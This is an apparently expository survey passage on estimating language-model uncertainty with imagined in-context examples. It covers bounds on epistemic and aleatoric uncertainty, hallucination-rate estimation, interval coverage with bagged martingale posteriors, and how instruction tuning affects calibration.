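Most of the models that Falck and colleagues tested came close to the martingale property on short paths of coin tosses but drifted from it on longer ones. Fully separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty requires an infinite path, but short paths can still bound each. A user can add a few imagined examples to the prompt and measure how much they reduce the loss that the model's own probabilities imply. For a coherent model, this reduction is a lower bound on the epistemic uncertainty, and the remaining loss is an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty.

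### Why the bounds hold

Suppose a forecaster must choose an action a before seeing an outcome y, and r(a, y) is the resulting loss. Under a prediction q, the lowest expected loss is

$$G(q)=\min_a\sum_y q(y)\,r(a,y).$$

If the forecaster must give a number for a coin toss and is scored by squared error, the best choice is the probability of heads, p, and G is the variance p(1 − p). With log loss, G is the entropy.

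Let R₀ be G for the model's current prediction, and let Rₖ be the average of G after the model has added k imagined data points to its prompt. If the model has the martingale property, then

$$R_0\ge R_1\ge R_2\ge\dots\ge R_\infty.$$

1. For any fixed action, the expected loss under a mixture of predictions is the same mixture of the expected losses.
2. A forecaster who learns which of the predictions applies can still take the action that was best for the mixture, and can sometimes do better. The average of G over several predictions is therefore never more than G of their average.
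3. By the martingale property, the current prediction is the average of the predictions after one more imagined point, so R₁ ≤ R₀. The same holds at every later step.
4. The prediction at any step is also the average of the limits that the path might reach from there, so R∞ ≤ Rₖ.

R∞ is the aleatoric part of the uncertainty and R₀ − R∞ is the epistemic part. The reduction R₀ − Rₖ is therefore a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty, and Rₖ is an upper bound on aleatoric uncertainty.

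How close the bounds come depends on how much data the prompt already contains. Under the flat-prior coin rule with squared error, k imagined tosses after n real ones recover a share k/(n + 2 + k) of the epistemic variance:

| Real tosses | 1 imagined toss | 4 imagined tosses | 10 imagined tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 67% | 83% |
| 4 | 14% | 40% | 63% |
| 15 | 6% | 19% | 37% |
| 50 | 2% | 7% | 16% |

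A few imagined examples are informative when the prompt contains only a few real ones. They would help the drug company little, because four imagined patients after 25 real ones on the same medicine would capture 13 percent of the reducible uncertainty.

For a coin, the covariance of two imagined tosses is a better tool than the bounds because, under exchangeability, it equals the whole epistemic variance. But it applies only to outcomes that can be multiplied together. The bounds work for any loss, including one defined on free-form text, and their proof needs only the martingale property.

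If the model lacks that property, the third step fails. Suppose a model has seen 35 heads in 50 tosses and gives heads a probability of 0.692, but its average prediction rises to 0.712 after it generates a few tosses of its own. This drift alone lowers the variance p(1 − p) by 0.0081. The epistemic variance under the flat-prior rule is 0.0040, so the supposed lower bound is at least twice the value it is meant to bound. Drift toward 1/2 would instead raise the variance and could make the estimate negative.

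Even for a coherent model, the reduction in uncertainty is only a forecast of what more data would do. Under the recency-weighted rule, that forecast is wrong for a real coin with a fixed bias.

### Similarity as the measure of loss

Entropy is a poor measure of loss for a translation or a paragraph of explanation, because many different texts can be equally good. Semantic entropy, which is computed after grouping answers by meaning, doesn't always help. Wang and Holmes describe a model whose replies all give the same answer but support it with different facts. Few of these replies imply one another, so semantic entropy is high even though the model has no uncertainty about the answer.

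The approach instead assumes that the user has a score S(a, y) for how similar a reply a is to a correct reply y, and defines the loss as r = −S. The score might come from a standard translation metric or from another language model acting as a judge. The best reply is the one with the highest expected similarity to the model's other possible replies, and its expected loss is the total uncertainty. The user doesn't need to list which differences between texts matter, because the score already reflects that.

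Epistemic uncertainty is then the excess risk of replying without the imagined examples. Let z be a set of imagined examples and y the model's reply to the user's query when z is in the prompt. The measure is

$$\underbrace{\min_a\,\mathbb E_{z}\,\mathbb E_{y\mid z}\,r(a,y)}_{\text{one reply for all }z}\;-\;\underbrace{\mathbb E_{z}\,\min_a\,\mathbb E_{y\mid z}\,r(a,y)}_{\text{a separate reply for each }z}.$$

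Both terms use replies that the model generates after the imagined examples, so a drift in the average prediction affects both and doesn't count as learning, unlike in the coin example above. But the result then describes the model's shifted prediction, which may not be the one the user receives.

Wang and Holmes prove that, for a Bayesian model, the excess risk approaches the full epistemic uncertainty as the number of imagined examples grows, provided that unlimited examples would reveal how the model answers the query. With few examples, the excess risk is a lower bound, which is tighter when the examples resemble the query. In the extreme case, a single imagined example repeats the query. Johnson and colleagues use this arrangement when they train a model on pairs of answers, so the excess risk generalises their idea to other inputs and losses.

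The estimate needs only samples. For each query in their experiment, Wang and Holmes generate five sets of four imagined examples and eight replies after each set, for a total of 60 generations. They take one reply from each set as a candidate for a and use the other 35 to estimate the expected losses. The first term uses the candidate with the lowest estimated loss over all 35 replies. For the second, they choose the best candidate separately for each set's seven remaining replies and average the five losses.

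Choosing separately for each group can never do worse than choosing once, so the estimate is never negative. When the true value is zero, sampling noise can therefore only push the estimate up. For example, suppose the model is asked to predict a fair coin toss, with a similarity of 1 for the same side and 0 otherwise. Imagined tosses don't help the model predict the real one, so the true excess risk is zero. But the more common side makes up 66 percent of a random group of seven replies on average, compared with 57 percent of a group of 35. The estimated epistemic uncertainty would be about 0.08, out of a total of 0.5. This bias is larger for queries with more random variation, so it can also distort a ranking of queries. More replies per group would reduce it.

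### Deciding which sentences need more examples

The translation experiment tests whether this measure can predict where real examples help. Wang and Holmes chose 500 English sentences to translate into Tamil and 500 to translate into Kurdish. A basic predictor was given four example translations, drawn at random. Another, which used more compute, was given 128, including the 124 most similar to the sentence being translated. The loss was calculated from chrF, a score based on how many short sequences of characters two translations share.

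To produce the imagined examples, Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the sentence in four ways, and the model under test translated the versions one after another. The user would then send the sentences with the highest estimated epistemic uncertainty to the expensive predictor. The area under the curve of average translation score against number of sentences sent measures how well this selection works.

With GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, choosing by epistemic uncertainty was significantly better than choosing at random, but choosing by total uncertainty wasn't always better than random. One would expect this if some sentences have many acceptable translations, because further examples can't remove that variation. The table gives the median advantage of epistemic over total uncertainty in the area under the curve, with the middle half of the results from 1,000 resamplings of the sentences.

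| Model | Tamil | Kurdish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) | 0.15 (0.08 to 0.22) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.15 (0.10 to 0.21) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.05 (0.00 to 0.09) | 0.02 (−0.02 to 0.06) |

All six medians are positive, but the ranges are narrow because they cover only half of the resamplings. If the differences are roughly normal, a 95 percent range would extend to about zero or below in every case. So the evidence that the measure beats chance is stronger than the evidence that it beats total uncertainty.

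Neither measure helped much with Gemini 1.5 Pro. Wang and Holmes suggest that the cause is poor calibration. A forecast of what the model would learn is of little use if the model's probabilities are badly wrong. The similarity implied by Gemini's probabilities differed from the similarity it achieved by 0.303 on average. The paper's text and table give different averages for the two GPT models, but Gemini's is about three times as large or more by either set of figures.

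Screening also takes a lot of compute. The 60 requests contain about 430 examples in total when sent separately, while one request to the 128-example predictor contains 128. The predictors in the experiment drew 16 samples per sentence, which makes the comparison more favourable to screening. Screening would save nothing for someone who wanted a single translation, unless the examples were expensive to obtain, for instance because a human translator had to write them.

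### Choosing the most informative example

A user can also improve the bound by looking for better imagined examples instead of generating more of them. Jayasekera and colleagues presented this approach, called variational uncertainty decomposition, at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. Let x* be the query and D the real data. For an additional input Z with an imagined answer U, they calculate

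$$V_a(Z)=\mathbb E_{U\mid Z,D}\,H\big[p(y\mid x^*,U,Z,D)\big],$$

which is the average entropy that remains after the model has seen the imagined answer. In a Bayesian model, this is an upper bound on the aleatoric uncertainty for every Z, so the smallest value is the best bound. It exceeds the true value by exactly the information that θ would still provide about y.

Jayasekera and colleagues give two proofs. One uses Bayes' rule to expand the entropy into the aleatoric part and a non-negative remainder. The other uses the data-processing inequality: because U is informative about y only through θ, it can't provide more information about y than θ does. Both proofs assume that the choice of Z alone gives the model no information, and that answers are independent given θ.

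In practice they use a single imagined example at a time. For a classification task, the procedure is:

1. Calculate the model's probabilities for the answer to x*, averaged over several random orderings of the real examples.
2. Choose a candidate input Z, for example a slightly altered version of x*, and calculate the probability of each label for it.
3. Add Z to the prompt with each possible label in turn, and calculate the new probabilities and entropy for x* each time.
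4. Average the new entropies, weighted by the probabilities of the labels, to get Vₐ(Z).
5. Average the new predictions in the same way, and discard Z if the result is too far from the prediction in step 1.
6. Repeat for the other candidates and keep the lowest Vₐ, or the total entropy if that is lower.

Because the procedure tries every label, it doesn't need to sample any paths. A yes-or-no task with 15 candidates takes 46 predictions, each averaged over the orderings. Most of these predictions can run at the same time, whereas each point on a path depends on the points before it. The user needs log-probabilities for labels, but samples are enough for numerical answers. Jayasekera and colleagues draw one number per ordering and fit a normal distribution to the results, which assumes that the model's predictions are roughly normal.

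A single example can't recover much of the epistemic uncertainty when there is little of it. Jayasekera and colleagues work out the case of Gaussian process regression, a Bayesian method for fitting smooth curves, with the query itself as the imagined input. Let t be the variance due to not knowing the curve, divided by the variance of the noise. The true epistemic uncertainty and the lower bound, in bits, are

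$$\tfrac12\log_2(1+t)\qquad\text{and}\qquad\tfrac12\log_2\frac{(1+t)^2}{1+2t}.$$

The bound is 85 percent of the true value for t = 99, 42 percent for t = 1, and only 1 percent for t = 0.01. They point out that the bound is accurate near the real data, where t is small. That is correct in absolute terms, because the bound and the true value are both close to zero there, but the bound would be useless for measuring how quickly the last of the uncertainty disappears.

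### Filtering out incoherent examples

Minimising over Z is risky when the model isn't Bayesian, because the search favours whichever example makes the model most certain, even if it is certain for a bad reason, such as copying. In a test on a simple classification problem, repeating the query as the imagined input gave the two Qwen models their lowest average entropies of the four ways to choose Z. It also shifted their average predictions more than slightly altering the query did. A coherent model's imagined answers would not shift the average prediction at all.

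Step 5 of the procedure is meant to catch this problem by measuring the KL divergence between the two predictions. Jayasekera and colleagues acknowledge that passing this filter is necessary for Bayesian behaviour but not sufficient. They also set the threshold to keep a certain number of candidates for each query, so the least bad candidates pass even if all of them shift the prediction badly.

The error can be large even when the divergence is small. For the coin with 35 heads in 50 tosses, the drift from 0.692 to 0.712 has a KL divergence of only 0.0014 bits, but it lowers the entropy by 0.025 bits, which is more than the entire epistemic uncertainty under the flat-prior rule (about 0.014 bits). This happens because the divergence grows with the square of the shift, whereas the entropy changes in proportion to the shift unless the prediction is near 1/2. A user could avoid the problem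 by subtracting Vₐ from the entropy of the average new prediction instead of the entropy of the original one, as Wang and Holmes's formula does.

### Experiments with the decomposition

Jayasekera and colleagues' results on simulated data looked right. With Qwen2.5-14B, the epistemic part was small near the examples in the prompt, grew with distance from them, and shrank as the prompt included more examples. The aleatoric part was largest where the classes overlapped, and in a regression task it was higher in a noisy region than in a less noisy one.

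They then used the decomposition to guide choices in a game with five buttons. One button pays out with a probability 0.2 higher than the others, and the program has 200 attempts to find and use it. On each attempt, the program presses the button with the highest sum of estimated reward and α times an uncertainty, where α sets how much the program explores. If the uncertainty is the total variance, the program keeps returning to buttons whose payouts are merely random. Epistemic variance should fall as the program learns about a button.

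They ran ten games in each of six settings with Qwen2.5-14B. With total variance, the model never used the best button in the second half of 10 to 80 percent of games, depending on the setting. With epistemic variance, this never happened. The average loss per attempt in the worst three games was also lower with epistemic variance in all six settings, for example 0.140 instead of 0.199, and the average over all ten games was lower in four. In two settings with Llama 3.1 8B, however, the worst games had higher losses with epistemic variance. UCB1, a standard algorithm that doesn't use a language model, lost 0.122 to 0.128 per attempt in its worst games, less than Qwen2.5-14B lost with epistemic variance in five of the six settings.

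The results for detecting unfamiliar questions were more mixed. The prompt held 15 examples from one collection of yes-or-no questions, and the task was to tell whether a new question came from that collection or another. Epistemic uncertainty did better than total uncertainty for four of the six pairs of collections. When the examples came from HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer, it ranked an unfamiliar question above a familiar one 78 percent of the time, whichever of the other two collections the unfamiliar question came from. For three other pairs the figure was below 50 percent, which is worse than guessing. The collections may differ in difficulty as well as subject, and a model can be more certain about easy questions of an unfamiliar kind than about hard ones like its examples.

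### Comparison with fitted paths

Jayasekera and colleagues compared their method with martingale posteriors by fitting four likelihoods to long paths from the same models. The table shows the gap between the total uncertainty from the fitted paths and the observed total for Qwen2.5-14B on two classification problems. A gap of 0 would be a perfect match.

| Likelihood fitted to the paths | Logistic regression data | Two interlocking half-moons |
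|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.35 | 2.38 |
| Quadratic | 3.62 | 2.80 |
| Cubic | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| Kernel-based | 7.82 | 1.53 |

The kernel-based likelihood was the worst choice for one problem and the best for the other. The linear likelihood was not the closest match even on the logistic regression data, which came from a linear model. A user who relies on fitted paths would therefore get quite different answers depending on the likelihood they choose, which the language model doesn't determine.

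The comparison favours variational decomposition, because that method takes the total directly from the model's predictions, so the two always match. The comparison doesn't check whether the method divides the total correctly. The paths also used one random ordering of the examples at each step, while the variational method averaged over several. Still, the variational method has the advantage of not requiring a choice of likelihood, especially for language tasks where nobody knows what a suitable likelihood would be, though it gives only a bound whose distance from the true value is unknown.

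### The posterior hallucination rate

Imagined examples can also help to estimate how often a model's answers would conflict with what it would learn from more data. Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, assume that each task has an unknown mechanism f, which gives the distribution of answers to every query. An answer is a hallucination if it falls outside a set of likely answers that has a probability of at least 1 − ε under f. The posterior hallucination rate is the probability of such an answer, averaged over the mechanisms that are plausible given the prompt:

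$$h_\varepsilon(x)=\iint \mathbf 1\{y\notin A(f,x)\}\;p(y\mid x,D)\;p(f\mid D)\,dy\,df.$$

The measure distinguishes ignorance from chance. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to all ten digits for the 50th decimal of π, but concentrates its probability on one digit along each path. The rate is then 0.9, because an answer from the original prompt conflicts with the path nine times out of ten. For a random digit, the rate is zero, because no answer is unusually improbable on any path.

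Since nobody can sample f directly, Jesson and colleagues replace it with a path. Their main algorithm adds imagined queries and answers to the prompt and calls a second algorithm to estimate the hallucination rate for that path. It does this for M paths and averages the results. For each path, the second algorithm works as follows:

1. Generate K answers to the user's query from the extended prompt, and record their log-probabilities.
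2. Find the value below which a share ε of these log-probabilities lie.
3. Generate K more answers from the original prompt, without the imagined examples.
4. Calculate the log-probability of each of these answers under the extended prompt, and count the share that falls below the value from step 2.

The last step makes the method hard to use with a closed model. The user needs the probability of an answer that the model produced from a different prompt, which isn't available if the provider returns log-probabilities only for newly generated text. For one-word labels, a list of the most probable tokens might be enough.

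To check the estimates against a known answer, Jesson and colleagues trained a small transformer on data from randomly generated functions. They used 40 paths of 100 imagined points. With few real points in the prompt, the estimate was close to the true hallucination rate. As the number of real points grew, both rates fell, but the estimate increasingly understated the true rate. Changing the number of paths, answers or imagined points made no difference.

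They suggest that the transformer's predictions may not be exactly right or exchangeable. They also note that the posterior rate averages over plausible functions, while the true rate concerns only one, and that the estimate was much closer to an exactly calculated posterior rate. But the test functions came from the same distribution as the training functions, so an exact Bayesian's posterior rate would equal the true rate on average. An average shortfall over 200 functions therefore suggests that errors in the transformer's predictions cause it.

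### Six language tasks

Jesson and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-2-7B on six classification tasks, with 2 to 32 real examples, 10 paths of five imagined examples each, and K = 50. They set ε to 0.75 when comparing the estimate with the share of wrong answers. This setting is strict because if the extended prompt gives some label a probability above 0.25, every other label counts as a hallucination. The estimate is then the chance that the model's answer differs from its most probable answer after the imagined examples.

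The estimate followed the error rate closely on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews, telling subjective from objective sentences, and sorting news by topic. It failed on deciding whether two medical questions have the same meaning and on two tests of whether one sentence implies another. Llama-2-7B did little better than guessing on these three, and Jesson and colleagues conclude that its predictions were too far from those of a suitable Bayesian model for the method to work.

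Another comparison on the same six tasks used real examples in place of imagined ones, and the reference for what counts as a hallucination was the model's own prediction after seeing these additional examples. The estimate worked on all six tasks, including those where the model was near chance. The estimate from imagined examples thus predicted fairly well how the model's answers would change with more data, but it couldn't predict whether those answers would be correct, because a model that can't do a task may still fail after seeing more examples.

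This also makes the measure less useful to a company that has only a prompt and no labelled test data. A low rate could mean that the model has learned the task, or that it has learned a wrong rule that further examples would not change. Jesson and colleagues adapt the same sampling procedure to estimate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and their estimates have the same ambiguity.

### Checking the imagined data against real data

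A follow-up, *Can Generative AI Solve Your In-Context Learning Problem?* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez and Blei, 2024), addresses this weakness by comparing imagined examples with real ones that the model hasn't seen. It adapts the posterior predictive check, a standard statistical test of whether a Bayesian model fits its data. If the model fits, real data should look like typical data that the model generates.

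Jesson and colleagues' procedure extends the prompt with imagined examples, then generates a further set of examples from the extended prompt. It calculates how improbable this set is under the model, averaged per token, and does the same for held-out real examples. The user repeats this several times with new imagined examples. The generative predictive p-value is the share of repetitions in which the generated set was at least as improbable as the real one. A low value means that the real examples are usually less probable under the model than its own examples, so the model is probably unsuitable for the task. Jesson and colleagues prove that, for a Bayesian model and infinitely many imagined examples, this value equals the ordinary posterior predictive p-value.

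They tested whether the p-value could separate two tasks that Llama-2-7B does well (film reviews and news topics) from two that it does badly (the medical questions and one of the tests of implication). With 20 paths of 10 imagined examples each, the classification was more accurate than a coin toss at every threshold they tried. That is a low standard, and four tasks are too few to show how well the method would work on others. Also, with only 20 paths, the p-value can fall below 0.05 only if none of the generated sets is as improbable as the real one.

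Another limitation is that the check averages over every token in an example. A medical question pair may have several dozen tokens, but its label has only one or two, so the p-value depends mainly on whether the questions resemble those the model would generate, and much less on whether it labels them correctly. A model that labels well could still fail the check because it assigns low probability to the questions' wording.

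Jesson and colleagues also tested skipping the imagined examples and generating the comparison set directly from the real prompt, which takes less computation. On simulated regression tasks, two imagined examples gave almost the same p-values as none, whereas 100 gave p-values close to those from an exact Bayesian model. Both versions could identify unsuitable tasks, but only the version with imagined examples also gave lower p-values when the prompt held too few real examples for accurate predictions. The researchers therefore recommend generating imagined examples when the user needs to know whether there is enough data, and skipping them when the only question is whether the model can do the task or when computing time is limited.

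## What the recovered posterior says about truth and error

A model can pass every test of coherence and still be wrong. If a language model's predictions are exactly exchangeable, its sampled paths reveal a genuine posterior. The spread of that posterior describes how much the model's predictions would change given more data of the kind it predicts. This spread also describes the model's distance from the truth only if the real data are of that kind.

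### When expected variance equals expected error

Falck and colleagues prove an identity that connects posterior variance to error. It concerns an imaginary experiment with a Bayesian model:

1. Draw a parameter θ₀ from the model's prior and treat it as the truth.
2. Generate n data points using θ₀.
3. Calculate the posterior from these data, and its mean $\bar\theta_n$.
4. Draw another value, θ, from the posterior.

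Given the data, θ and θ₀ have the same distribution, because the posterior is by definition the distribution of θ₀ given the data. Their average squared distances from the posterior mean are therefore equal:

$$\mathbb E\,(\theta-\bar\theta_n)^2=\mathbb E\,(\theta_0-\bar\theta_n)^2.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior variance and the right-hand side is the squared error of the estimate, both averaged over repetitions of the experiment. For the flat-prior coin rule, each equals 1/(6(n + 2)). After 50 tosses this is 0.0032, or a typical error of about 0.06.

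As Falck and colleagues note, the identity applies only to data from the prior predictive distribution, the data sets that steps 1 and 2 would produce. Real coins may not resemble draws from the model's prior. With a flat prior, the identity can nearly hold anyway. If every coin is fair, for example, the average posterior variance and the average squared error after 50 tosses are both about 0.0046.

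A strong prior takes more data to correct when it is wrong. Suppose an exchangeable model predicts as if 500 heads and 500 tails had preceded the prompt, perhaps because nearly all the coins in its training text were close to fair. If a real coin lands heads 70 percent of the time and the prompt contains 35 heads in 50 tosses, the model estimates θ at 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.015, so the true value is 12 standard deviations away. Reducing the error to two standard deviations would take about 46,000 tosses.

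In the extreme case, a model always gives the same wrong answer, such as 7 for the 50th decimal digit of π, which is 0. This model has no uncertainty of either kind. The identity still holds, because a "true" answer drawn from the model's prior is always 7.

### How often an interval contains the true value

Statisticians judge intervals by their coverage, the share of repeated data sets for which the interval contains the true value. A 95 percent interval should have 95 percent coverage, but its coverage can be lower when the model is misspecified, meaning it can't reproduce the process that generated the data.

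Wang, Fong and Frazier (2026), in *Bagged Martingale Posteriors*, compare two variances. The path variance is the spread of the final estimates across paths that start from one real data set. The sampling variance is how much the centre of the posterior would vary from one real data set to another. If the posterior settles on the right value, a nominal 95 percent interval in large samples has a coverage of

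$$2\,\Phi\!\left(1.96\sqrt{\frac{\text{path variance}}{\text{sampling variance}}}\right)-1,$$

where Φ is the cumulative probability of a standard normal distribution. The coverage is right only if the two variances are equal.

A rule for estimating a mean illustrates this. It draws each imagined measurement from a normal distribution centred on the running mean, with half the variance of the real data. The running mean is a martingale and the intervals are centred correctly, but because the variance ratio is 1/2, the formula gives a coverage of 83 percent. In simulations with 100 to 500 real data points, coverage was between 77 and 86 percent.

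A rule for predicting coin tosses can have the same problem while satisfying the martingale property exactly. Suppose a model moves its prediction toward each new toss by three-quarters as much as a running average would. With a long record of n tosses, its estimates vary around the true θ with a variance of 1.125θ(1 − θ)/n, but its paths have a variance of 0.5625θ(1 − θ)/n. The ratio is again 1/2. The spread shrinks at the usual rate as data accumulate, so Falck and colleagues' check of that rate would not reveal the problem, but reordering the real tosses would reveal it, because this rule gives early tosses more weight than late ones.

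Wang and colleagues propose bagging as a remedy. The user draws data sets of the same size from the real data with replacement and starts a few paths from each, instead of starting every path from the real data. The variance of the pooled estimates is then the sum of the path variance and the sampling variance, so the intervals are never too narrow in large samples if the posterior is centred correctly. The number of imagined points stays the same. In the example with the mean, coverage rose to between 97 and 99.5 percent.

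In their regression experiment, bagging brought coverage closer to 95 percent but made the intervals much longer. The experiment had 250 observations and 200 coefficients, 50 of them nonzero. The prediction rule assumed constant noise, but the true noise had five times the variance for some observations. Without bagging, the 95 percent intervals covered the nonzero coefficients 78.5 percent of the time with one way of fitting the starting estimate and 70.2 percent with another. Bagging raised these figures to 92.4 and 94.7 percent, but made the intervals about 4 and 2.5 times as long. When the noise was constant, bagging with the first way of fitting made the intervals nearly 4 times as long and raised coverage only from 90.5 to 91.4 percent.

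An ordinary Bayesian posterior with the same wrong assumption about noise covered its target 78.7 percent of the time, almost the same as the unbagged martingale posterior. The weakness therefore comes from the wrong noise assumption, not from replacing a prior with predictions. Coverage was worst for the 75th percentile of skewed data, where two versions of a martingale method covered their target between 32.5 and 44.5 percent of the time. Bagging raised this to between 81 and 92.5 percent.

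Ng and colleagues found better coverage with TabPFN, even though it appears to violate the martingale property. In 26 of 30 settings, each tested on 100 data sets, its 95 percent regions had at least 90 percent coverage. The main failures were on four synthetic classification tasks, where coverage ranged from 78 to 91 percent. The standard Bayesian method they used for comparison had only 52 to 60 percent coverage on those tasks. Together, the two papers suggest that the martingale property doesn't guarantee good coverage, and that a rule can cover well despite slightly violating it.

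### What carries over to a language model

Falck and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 generated measurements with a variance of 0.711 when the stated variance was 1. If its mean otherwise responded to new data like a running average, the variance formula suggests that its 95 percent intervals would contain the true value about 90 percent of the time.

Bagging also needs only samples. The drug company could draw 50 new sets of 50 records from its real ones, with replacement, put each set in a prompt and generate four paths from each. But the proof assumes that the predictions converge and that the centre of the posterior behaves regularly. Nobody has established either for a general-purpose language model. A model might also react oddly to duplicate records.

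Bagging also does not correct a posterior centred on the wrong value. For the model with the strong prior toward fair coins, resampling the 50 tosses would raise the standard deviation only from 0.0154 to 0.0157, and the true value would still be 12 standard deviations from the centre.

Another option is to build the coherence outside the language model. *Frozen Priors, Fluid Forecasts*, by Ruiz-Mazo and Garg, mixes real data with samples from a generator that never updates. A Dirichlet schedule sets the balance between the two. In its standard form, the schedule works like a Pólya urn whose starting balls come from the generator. With 20 real samples and GPT-2 as the generator, the resulting intervals covered the true value about 90 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the bootstrap. The method quantifies uncertainty about averages, such as a mean score or an alert rate. It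 uses the language model's background knowledge but not its ability to learn from the prompt.

One trial can't show a method's coverage, which is how often its intervals contain the true value, because a single interval either contains it or doesn't. Ng and colleagues tested coverage on real data by treating a large data set as the whole population, repeatedly drawing small samples from it and checking each interval against the known answer. A company with several thousand old records on ibuprofen could do the same with prompts that each contain 50 patients' records. If the true coverage were 95 percent, 200 repetitions would estimate it with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

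### Calibration before and after instruction tuning

Coverage concerns an estimate of a population, while calibration is the corresponding standard for single answers. Wang and Holmes extended calibration to free-form text by comparing the loss implied by a model's own samples with the loss its replies incur. If the samples imply an expected loss of 0.3 for a group of questions, the average loss of the replies to those questions should also be 0.3.

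In 2024, Wang and Holmes applied this to 1,000 questions from each of five collections, sampling ten replies per question and using GPT-4o mini to judge whether replies agreed. Tian and colleagues had earlier found that instruction tuning raised the calibration error of token probabilities by 0.1 to 0.2. When Wang and Holmes compared Llama 3.1 70B before and after instruction tuning, calibration worsened much less, except on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The sampled replies also generally gave better-calibrated uncertainty than asking the model how confident it was, again except on TruthfulQA.

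In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) covered many more models than earlier work, running over 650 evaluations across the Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They sampled 50 replies to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning and used the share of the most common answer as the model's confidence. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, whatever their size. Instruction-tuned models were often overconfident.

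Nakkiran and colleagues explain calibration as a result of minimizing log loss. Suppose that, on some set of questions, a model's most common answer makes up 70 percent of its samples but is right only 60 percent of the time. Lowering the probability of those answers would reduce the loss, so training should remove the discrepancy. But because the model generates one token at a time, it can make this correction only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to end up with each answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested this by training a small add-on to predict the distribution of a model's answers. Models whose distributions were easier to predict were also better calibrated.

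The theory also explains why written reasoning harmed calibration on mathematics problems. A model usually can't predict its final answer before working through the problem. Base models that reasoned first were underconfident. On a set of school-level problems, their most common answer was almost always right, but it made up well under 100 percent of the sampled answers.

The two studies don't contradict each other. Wang and Holmes compared one model before and after tuning, and scored a randomly chosen reply with a graded similarity measure. Nakkiran and colleagues scored the most common answer across many models with different kinds of training. Neither study tested whether the models divide uncertainty correctly, and calibrated single predictions don't guarantee that they do. Conversely, Kim and colleagues found that making repeated answers more coherent did not consistently improve calibration.

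### Why preferred replies are not predictions

If 60 percent of patients recover, the best prediction under log loss is 0.6. Suppose a developer instead gives a reward of 1 whenever the model's reply matches what happened. If the model says "recovers" with probability q, its expected reward is

$$0.6\,q+0.4\,(1-q),$$

which is highest at q = 1. The model should always say "recovers". That is the best single reply, but it no longer describes the patients.

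Many training methods soften this effect with a penalty for moving away from the original model. If p is the original distribution, r(y) is the expected reward for reply y and β is the strength of the penalty, the best distribution is proportional to

$$p(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

With β = 0.1, the probability of "recovers" rises from 0.60 to 0.92. A path sampled from such a model has too many patients with the more likely outcome, like a path sampled at a low temperature. Real rewards depend on what human or automated judges prefer, which may have even less to do with frequencies.

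Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. Consistent with the theory, the base model and a version further trained with log loss on example replies were better calibrated than a version that also underwent direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tests whether a model can draw samples from a stated distribution, which is closer to what the path method requires. It measures the total variation distance between the target and the samples, the largest difference in the probability of any event. Instruction tuning increased this distance by an average of 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.26 for Mistral 7B and 0.34 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models weren't reliable either, and all three failed on both targets with five options.

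The Mistral result complicates the theory, because Mistral's developers describe the model's tuning as log-loss training on example replies, without preference training. Log loss teaches a model to match the replies in its training data, which rarely include thousands of independent draws from one distribution. More training on ordinary text or code seems harmless by comparison. The coding version of Qwen2.5 had a distance of 0.168, against 0.203 for the base model. A base model therefore seems safer for sampled paths, but it still needs to be tested.

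Tuning can also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compares the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on paraphrases of the same questions. Differences between paraphrases account for a larger share of the variation in the chat version than in the base version. A user who writes only one prompt would not see that part of the uncertainty.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes 12 models for random sampling. Most of them scored lower on an aggregate measure of ability afterward, but their ability to predict ordinary text mostly survived. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) adds a reward that makes agreement among a model's sampled answers track their correctness. This could make low agreement a better warning of error on questions with known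 answers, but it does not train the model to generate hypothetical patients in realistic proportions.

### How many kinds of uncertainty are there?

Even a well-calibrated model leaves open which part of its uncertainty deserves the name "epistemic". *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* distinguishes the reduction in uncertainty that real data would bring from the reduction that a model forecasts with imagined data:

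$$h[p_n]-\mathbb E_{\text{real data}}\,h[p_{n+m}]\qquad\text{and}\qquad h[p_n]-\mathbb E_{\text{imagined data}}\,h[p_{n+m}].$$

Here h is any measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, and m is the number of new points. Sampled paths can give only the second quantity, which is an estimate of the first.

The estimated change in entropy can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a fair coin lands heads three times in a row. The flat-prior rule then gives heads a probability of 0.8, with an entropy of 0.72 bits. If further tosses were sampled from the rule's own predictions, this entropy would fall by an average of 0.12 bits in the long run. With real tosses, the prediction would return to 1/2 and the entropy would rise by 0.28 bits.

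Another dispute is about the labels. Suppose a bag holds two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent. A user asks about the next toss of "the coin" without saying which one, and both are equally likely. The total uncertainty about the toss is one bit. Asking the user which coin they mean would remove 0.53 bits on average and leave 0.47.

| Account | The 0.53 bits that a question would remove | The 0.47 bits that remain |
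|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues; Walha and colleagues | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
| Falck and colleagues, if each path keeps to one coin | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
| Nguyen-Hien and colleagues | Epistemic | Aleatoric, if no available experiment would reduce it |
| Vashurin and colleagues | Specification | Residual aleatoric |

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that an available experiment could reduce, where the experiment might be a question to the user, a search for more context or a change in the model's weights. They object that Hou and colleagues call uncertainty about the user's meaning aleatoric but suggest reducing it by asking the user. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' definition also answers Young's objection, because one experiment (treating a child) can reduce an uncertainty that another (treating more adults) cannot. The drawback is that someone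 must specify the experiment before the uncertainty estimate can be interpreted.

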